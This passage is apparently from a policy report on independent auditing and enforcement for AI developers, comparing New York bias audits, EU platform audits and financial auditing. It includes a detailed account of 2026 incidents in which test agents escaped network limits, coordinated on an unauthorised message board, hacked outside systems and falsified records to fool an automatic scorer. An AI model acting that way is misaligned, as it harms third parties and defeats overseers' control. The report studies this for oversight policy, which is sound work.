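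Licensing auditors sets a minimum standard and gives them a reason to be careful, because they could lose their licence. California's register of auditors could develop into a licensing system, and Virginia is considering one. Under either system, a company could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor.

Liability would make auditors pay when they negligently approve something dangerous. Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books, as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. But the threat of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the books. Unlimited liability might also drive small nonprofits out of the field and leave it to large firms with good insurance. A sensible rule would hold auditors liable for carelessness or concealment, but protect those who did competent work and missed a flaw that others would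 also have missed.

| Remedy | Evaluator shopping | Dependence on fees | Social capture | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | Prevents it | Helps if the company does not set the fee | Helps a little; more if auditors rotate | No effect |
| Public ratings | Exposes lenient auditors | Helps a little | May reveal it | No effect |
| Pooled funding | Helps only if the fund also chooses | Removes it | No effect | No effect |
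| Licensing | Excludes the worst auditors | Can ban other business with the client | Can require cooling-off periods | Can set rules for reports |
| Liability | Makes a careless pass expensive | Gives a reason to resist the client | Gives a reason to keep some distance | Little effect |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic already answers the objection about fees and partly answers the one about redaction, because METR can say when a redaction mattered. It does not answer the objections about choice or social closeness, though AB 1 would answer the one about choice. California could combine the two approaches by assigning evaluators, giving them the access that METR now has, and letting a public office decide disputes over what they may publish.

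## What earlier audit requirements achieved

Illinois's audits of AI developers do not start until 2027, so nobody knows yet how well they will work. Governments already require outside audits of private companies in other areas, such as AI hiring tools in New York City, large online platforms in the European Union, and financial accounts. Few New York employers published an audit. Nearly all the platforms in the EU did, but researchers question how much the auditors tested. Financial audits failed badly at Enron, but improved somewhat after a public body began inspecting the auditors.

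### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would still comply.

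In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

| Employers searched | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

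The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. But an audit is supposed to be easy to find, and the students found one for about 5% of employers.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one of them need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply and does not have to tell anyone. When an employer posts nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it uses no such tool, has decided that it is exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

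Employers also had a good reason not to publish poor results. A low impact ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing for discrimination, whereas the penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the Cornell team collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Lara Groves and colleagues, in a companion study, that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, are below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

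For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

The published ratios were also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose that, in the example above, another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30 and their impact ratio 0.6. If it selected them all, the rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 0.63 and the ratio about 1.3. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been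 below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

Some audits contained hardly any evidence about the employer that posted them. The law lets employers pool data with others that use the same tool, so an employer's audit might include none of its own applicants. Auditors can also use test data when real data are scarce, and some gave imaginary applicants randomly generated scores.

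The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to catch such problems. It relied on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

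Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that performs bias audits itself, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of those concerned the auditors' independence. They also say the hotline advised one test caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, which matters because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them.

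Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC and lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities. Better enforcement would help with the 32 companies that published something, but it would do less about employers that have decided they are exempt, unless the department investigates how they use their tools.

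The worst flaw in Local Law 144 was that employers could decide privately whether it applied to them. An audit law for AI developers that used California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would leave less room for argument about who was covered. But developers rarely publish how many operations they use, so outsiders who found no audit would, like the Cornell students, often be unable to tell whether a developer had broken the law or wasn't covered by it.

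### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act makes clear which companies need an audit. The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and publishes the list. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance with the Act's rules on matters such as illegal content, advertising to children and risks to elections. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) could therefore name the only two services missing from the second round of reports, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX.

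The first 19 services published their audits in late 2024, and large accounting firms had done almost all of them. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and the smaller FTI Consulting audited X, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* notes that many of the large firms already did business with the platforms.

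Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. An auditor can reach a positive, positive-with-comments or negative opinion. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, under the text of Article 37 reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). A comparison by KPMG (2026) gives these shares:

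| Opinion | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Each column adds up to 100% without counting obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and some of those were among the most important. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) describes how EY, Deloitte and KPMG tried to establish a norm against giving negative opinions on matters that the Commission was already investigating. The firms had some reason for caution, since the Commission might later contradict them. But the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects serious problems, so the audits were least useful to the public on the matters that most needed an independent view.

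The overall opinions look far worse than the results in the table. In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, an adult video site, received a fully positive one, and Snapchat's was positive with comments, according to KPMG. A platform that fails one obligation gets the same negative overall opinion as one that fails thirty. Auditors of AI developers could easily repeat this mistake if they have to give a whole company a single grade.

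A platform that does not get a positive opinion has a month to set out what it will change, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. Companies corrected some faults. The 2025 audit of the Google Play app store, published by Google (2025), has a separate category for obligations that the service had only partly met but had since fixed, either in response to the previous audit or during the year under review. The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% also suggests that companies corrected faults, but it is weak evidence of better conduct, because four services were new to the second round and a missing document is much easier to fix than a harmful recommendation system.

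Researchers criticise the auditors' methods more than their verdicts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on a few rules, including the ban on using children's personal data to target advertising at them. It found that auditors tested the same rule inconsistently and without much technical depth. The auditors followed a general assurance standard derived from accounting, under which they inspect documents, interview managers and check that a control works on the day they look. This approach suits accounting ledgers, which stay the same unless someone changes them, better than recommendation systems, which respond differently to every user.

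Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations for why it recommends a video. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only that users receive an explanation would have passed the feature. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users, such as teenagers, and record which advertisements they see. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reviews the audit reports of 19 services and also finds serious problems in how auditors verified what platforms publish about themselves.

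X's case illustrates a risk of letting platforms choose their own auditors. FTI Consulting gave X negative opinions on several matters under investigation, including how the platform manages risks to society, and X hired a different firm the next year. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, according to DSA Observatory. X may have had other reasons, but its replacement of the most critical auditor could make other firms less willing to criticize platforms they want to keep as clients.

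Europe got its audit reports and New York City did not because Europe had a public list of covered companies, backed by fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. There is no such list yet for audits of AI developers. New York State's new registration portal could produce one, but companies must register themselves, and the state does not require audits. Outside assessors of AI developers such as METR and Apollo Research use better methods than the platforms' auditors did, because they test how models behave as well as reading company documents. That advantage could be lost if compulsory audits go mostly to large accounting firms that use the same methods they used on the platforms.

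### Financial auditing

Since the 1930s, the United States has required companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts audited. The audit is meant to protect investors, but the company pays for it. This arrangement went badly wrong at Enron, a Texas energy company. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The following month, Andersen removed Carl Bass from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods.

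That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by $586 million since 1997, and it went bankrupt in December. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen's clients had left.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay for their own audits, but the Act stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the partner in charge to hand over the audit to another partner after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of each audit firm's work and can fine or bar auditors.

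The best evidence that inspection helped comes from foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect these companies' local auditors, while others, including China, long refused. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely than the others to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. In 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings once the PCAOB had begun inspecting auditors, which suggests they trusted the figures more.

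Inspection has not made audits reliable, however. In 39% of the audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2024, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The figure for the four largest US firms was 20%. Inspectors often choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors can also be influenced. KPMG hired several former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this.

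Esther Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors, a change Sarbanes–Oxley did not make. Their two-year experiment, published in 2013, covered pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. The experiment is still the strongest evidence for assigning auditors, as California's AB 1 would, and for checking their work.

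Inspection, which means reopening a finished audit to see whether the evidence supports its conclusion, made the clearest difference in financial auditing, but audits of AI developers are not inspected. California's register will control who may offer an AI audit, which is a weaker safeguard. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose would inspect audits, but without detailed rules like those the PCAOB checks audits against. Financial auditors also learn about many of their mistakes when a company goes bankrupt or corrects its accounts, whereas an auditor who wrongly clears an AI model may not find out until the model causes serious harm.

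## A test case: the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face found the break-in itself, rather than learning of it through a disclosure rule, a regulator or an outside auditor. OpenAI traced it to its own agents a week after it ended, although OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May. OpenAI took much longer to report other incidents, including a June breach of an Australian government website.

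### From the first signs to disclosure

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. OpenAI described what happened instead in a technical report on 26 August.

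| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this, but the concern did not reach those in charge of incident response |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests two days later |
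| 11–13 July | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, find the connection and tell Hugging Face |
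| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

The agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they had also hacked four other services outside the company.

OpenAI therefore missed three chances to intervene before the attack. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

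### METR's investigation

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let METR investigate, with help from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

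OpenAI called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack, though it also described how agents reasoned about the test's automatic scorer. The outside team, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This is more worrying than ordinary cheating because the same skill could help a model defeat other kinds of oversight. At least 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the examples the team found were small experiments. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

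METR also got better evidence by asking for more. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in their drafts that the evidence had gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set.

OpenAI, however, limited their remit to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later attack on its own systems. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards and its response. METR could therefore establish what the agents did, but the explanation of why staff let the tests continue comes from OpenAI.

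OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had influenced some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but not their main findings.

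There was so much material that the team also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

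Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It emailed an address for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

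Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying it treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident because the agents had compromised other people's systems. The company said it considered the wiki case another example of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and had already described similar examples. This distinction does not explain the Medicare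 delay, since that agent had also broken into someone else's system.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases and introduced a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The cases came from training or testing and included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). In mid-October, OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of these "critical", but did not find or disclose them until months after they happened.

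### Reporting duties and what an auditor could have seen

No law clearly required OpenAI to report any of these incidents.

| Incident | When OpenAI reported it | Legal duty to report | What an evaluator inside OpenAI could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | Arguable under SB 53 | Staff concerns in May; alerts on 27 June and 5 July |
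| Medicare portal, 19 June | 10 September, 83 days later | None apparent | The security team's record, by 12 August |
| German wiki | Weeks later, after others had exposed it | None apparent | Agents' unexpected use of the internet |
| Other published cases | September and October | Unlikely under SB 53 | Records of training and tests, if anyone reviewed them |

The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California's SB 53 was in force, but these incidents caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. Its only definition of a reportable incident that might fit the Hugging Face attack covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Agents did falsify records, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer, so lawyers could argue either way. OpenAI's technical report does not show whether the model responsible was above SB 53's computing threshold.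 Since incident reports are confidential, the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

If SB 53 applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the incident, 15 days after it linked the attack to its agents. It told the public two weeks before that deadline. The law would have been more useful if it had covered near misses. A 15-day deadline from 26 May, when agents first got around the internet restrictions, would have expired on 10 June, a month before the attack. A report would have forced someone senior to decide whether the tests were safe, though it would not have stopped them by itself.

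The EU's Code of Practice requires reports at a lower level of harm, but its duties mainly apply to models on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market but accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though its government plans to introduce one in 2027.

Rules that apply at release would not have covered most of this. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so no release report or certificate would have been due. The behaviour had also developed during training. In some exercises, agents received a reward for getting around a restriction to reach the answer, which made them more likely to do so again. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. An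 auditor who tested only the public product could therefore have given it a favourable and accurate report.

An evaluator with METR's later level of access at Anthropic would have had a better chance. The people handling the 5 July incident did not know the significance of the agents' messages, which another team had seen in May. An evaluator who talked to both teams could have made the connection. But OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests, and tens of thousands of agents were running at once. Wijk and colleagues knew what to look for and still used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse the records. An evaluator would probably not have found the Medicare breach any sooner, but could have seen the August record and asked why nobody had told Australia.

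Outside assessors had already found that AI agents sometimes act without permission. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun for its company-wide assessment in early 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). But these findings did not give any outsider the power to stop a test at OpenAI.

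### OpenAI's own pause

On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model behind the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

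The two main reasons OpenAI gave were the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It said it needed time to secure its research systems and monitor more of its agents' activity. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

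This was much narrower than the halt the 2023 letter proposed. OpenAI chose what to stop and when to resume, and METR's remit did not include checking the company's fixes. Even so, a leading developer stopped valuable work in the middle of a race because its safeguards had fallen behind its models. The Future of Life Institute had made a similar argument for a pause in 2023, though it wanted all companies to stop together. In September OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Proposals for a wider slowdown followed.

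### Whether the response worked

There is a good case that disclosure and outside investigation worked. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it found the connection and told the public the next day. Six weeks after the attack, anyone could read a detailed company report and a separate one by outsiders who had seen the agents' unedited reasoning. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Wijk and colleagues called the investigation "an excellent precedent".

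But all of this came after the harm, and most of it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Public authorities acted even later. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and California sued in November. The Medicare breach is stronger evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure, because OpenAI had a written record of it for four weeks before telling the affected agency.

The critical reading is more convincing on harm prevention. OpenAI staff knew that agents were getting around their restrictions about six weeks before the attack, and no outside rule required the company to act. Publishing the facts afterwards can improve future tests, but only if someone finds out why people failed to respond to this one.

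On 28 July, METR had proposed that companies routinely log these incidents and that independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the causes of the most serious ones, The Decoder reported. The agreement it reached with OpenAI the next day was narrower and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. An investigator with legal powers, like those who examine air crashes, could have required answers to both questions.

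## When enforcement stops a system

In 2026 no outsider could order OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But public authorities have stopped AI products in other cases. In 2023 an order from Italy's data protection regulator kept ChatGPT offline there for four weeks. Since 2019 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has made several companies destroy models. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful model for almost three weeks. None of these orders stopped a company from training other models, but in November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California court for an order that would do so.

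### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a data breach at ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment details. Ten days later the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop using the personal data of people in Italy. According to Digital Watch's *Italian SA imposes temporary limitation on ChatGPT processing of Italian users’ data*, the Garante found that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and had no age check to protect children from unsuitable answers. OpenAI risked a fine if it did not say within 20 days what it would do.

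The order restricted the use of data, but a chatbot cannot answer people in Italy without handling their data. OpenAI therefore blocked access from Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded, and the service stayed offline there from 31 March to 28 April.

OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked the regulator to withdraw the order, according to Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The regulator set out its conditions in that decision, and Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them. To get the service back, OpenAI:

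- published a notice explaining what data it trained on;
- let people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training;
- asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent;
- let people ask for false statements about them to be erased, since it said that correcting them was technically impossible.

OpenAI stopped citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training and relied on legitimate interest instead. It did not have to retrain or delete a model, so ChatGPT came back still trained on the data whose collection the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had questioned.

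The regulator kept investigating, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people, ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. According to ThePrint, OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times what it had earned in Italy over the period, which would put those earnings at roughly €750,000.

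OpenAI appealed, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country normally answers to that country's regulator on matters that affect several member states. Ireland's regulator became the lead authority for OpenAI on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it decided the fine. The judge held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. She rejected the Garante's argument that it could still punish breaches completed before 15 February, and left OpenAI's nine other objections undecided. The Garante had already removed its decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

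The emergency order therefore achieved more than the fine. It changed OpenAI's conduct within a month, while the fine took 20 months and was later overturned. National regulators can still act urgently against a company whose lead regulator is Ireland's, but such measures last at most three months. They also work best on companies that want to stay in the market. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had told the Garante that European law did not apply to it.

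### Model deletion orders

If a company collects data unlawfully, trains a model on it and then deletes only the data, it keeps most of the benefit. A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires the company to destroy the model too. The FTC has used such orders more than any other authority. Its main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and lets the agency order a company to stop them and undo their effects. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, so deletion is one of its stronger remedies.

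| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It tricked Facebook users into handing over profile data | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Face recognition models built with users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | It collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission | Models built on the children's data |
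| Ring, 2023 | It let staff watch customers' private videos and used them to train software | Models derived from the videos |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its face recognition wrongly marked shoppers as thieves | Photos of shoppers and models built with them |

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, also had to stop using face recognition surveillance for five years. Of these orders, this is the most like a pause, although it covers only one company and one use. The order against Everalbum did limited damage. The company had already closed its photo app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said its latest face recognition model did not use the app's photos.

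No deletion order has covered a frontier model, for several reasons. The FTC first has to show that a company obtained the data unlawfully, and scraping public websites breaks no general federal privacy law. The companies in the table had broken promises, taken children's data or misused private images. They had also trained fairly small models on data that the FTC could identify. To be sure of removing even a little unlawful data from a frontier model, a company would have to retrain it from scratch, which a judge might well consider disproportionate.

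Courts have also rarely tested the FTC's orders. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not defend itself, and the other four companies settled. A developer whose main product was at stake would almost certainly fight such an order. When authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, even a $1.5 billion settlement left its models intact.

Political support for such orders has weakened too. The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023 and has announced no result. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the agency to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order that had barred a small company, Rytr, from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews.

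### Fines and withdrawal powers

The penalties California and New York set for AI developers do not take a model off the market. A large developer that breaks California's SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Commission has had much stronger powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It would normally start by demanding documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The two sides may negotiate before the Commission requires any action, and it can make the developer's promises binding. It can then require the developer to comply with the AI Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have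 the developer withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer, including for refusing these demands, up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

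OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $3.1 million an hour, and Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion. The table compares the largest fines with each company's annual revenue, estimated as four times its revenue for that quarter. A real European fine would depend on revenue in the previous financial year, when both companies took in less.

| Maximum fine | OpenAI | Anthropic |
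|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 20 minutes of revenue | 11 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | 1 hour | 34 minutes |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover | $800 million, or 11 days | $1.4 billion, or 11 days |
| GDPR: 4% of turnover | $1.1 billion, or 15 days | $1.8 billion, or 15 days |

Fines under SB 53 can add up over many violations, but a hundred of them would cost OpenAI less than a day and a half of revenue. Even the maximum European fine is small compared with the $12.3 billion operating loss that OpenAI's investors absorbed in that quarter. A developer could treat any of these fines as a cost of business. Withdrawal is harder to absorb, because the company loses its European sales while the order lasts and its customers can switch to a competitor in the meantime.

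### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already used export controls, which were not written for AI safety, to have a frontier model withdrawn. These controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain technology reaches foreign nationals, even those living in the United States.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that a government directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive barred every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

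Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials before the shutdown. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government knew about the release beforehand and did not object.

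Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said the government's letter gave no details of the danger, that other companies' public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants legislation to set out a fair process based on technical evidence. It had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but its objection about process is a good one, because a company that does not know what it has done wrong cannot easily fix it.

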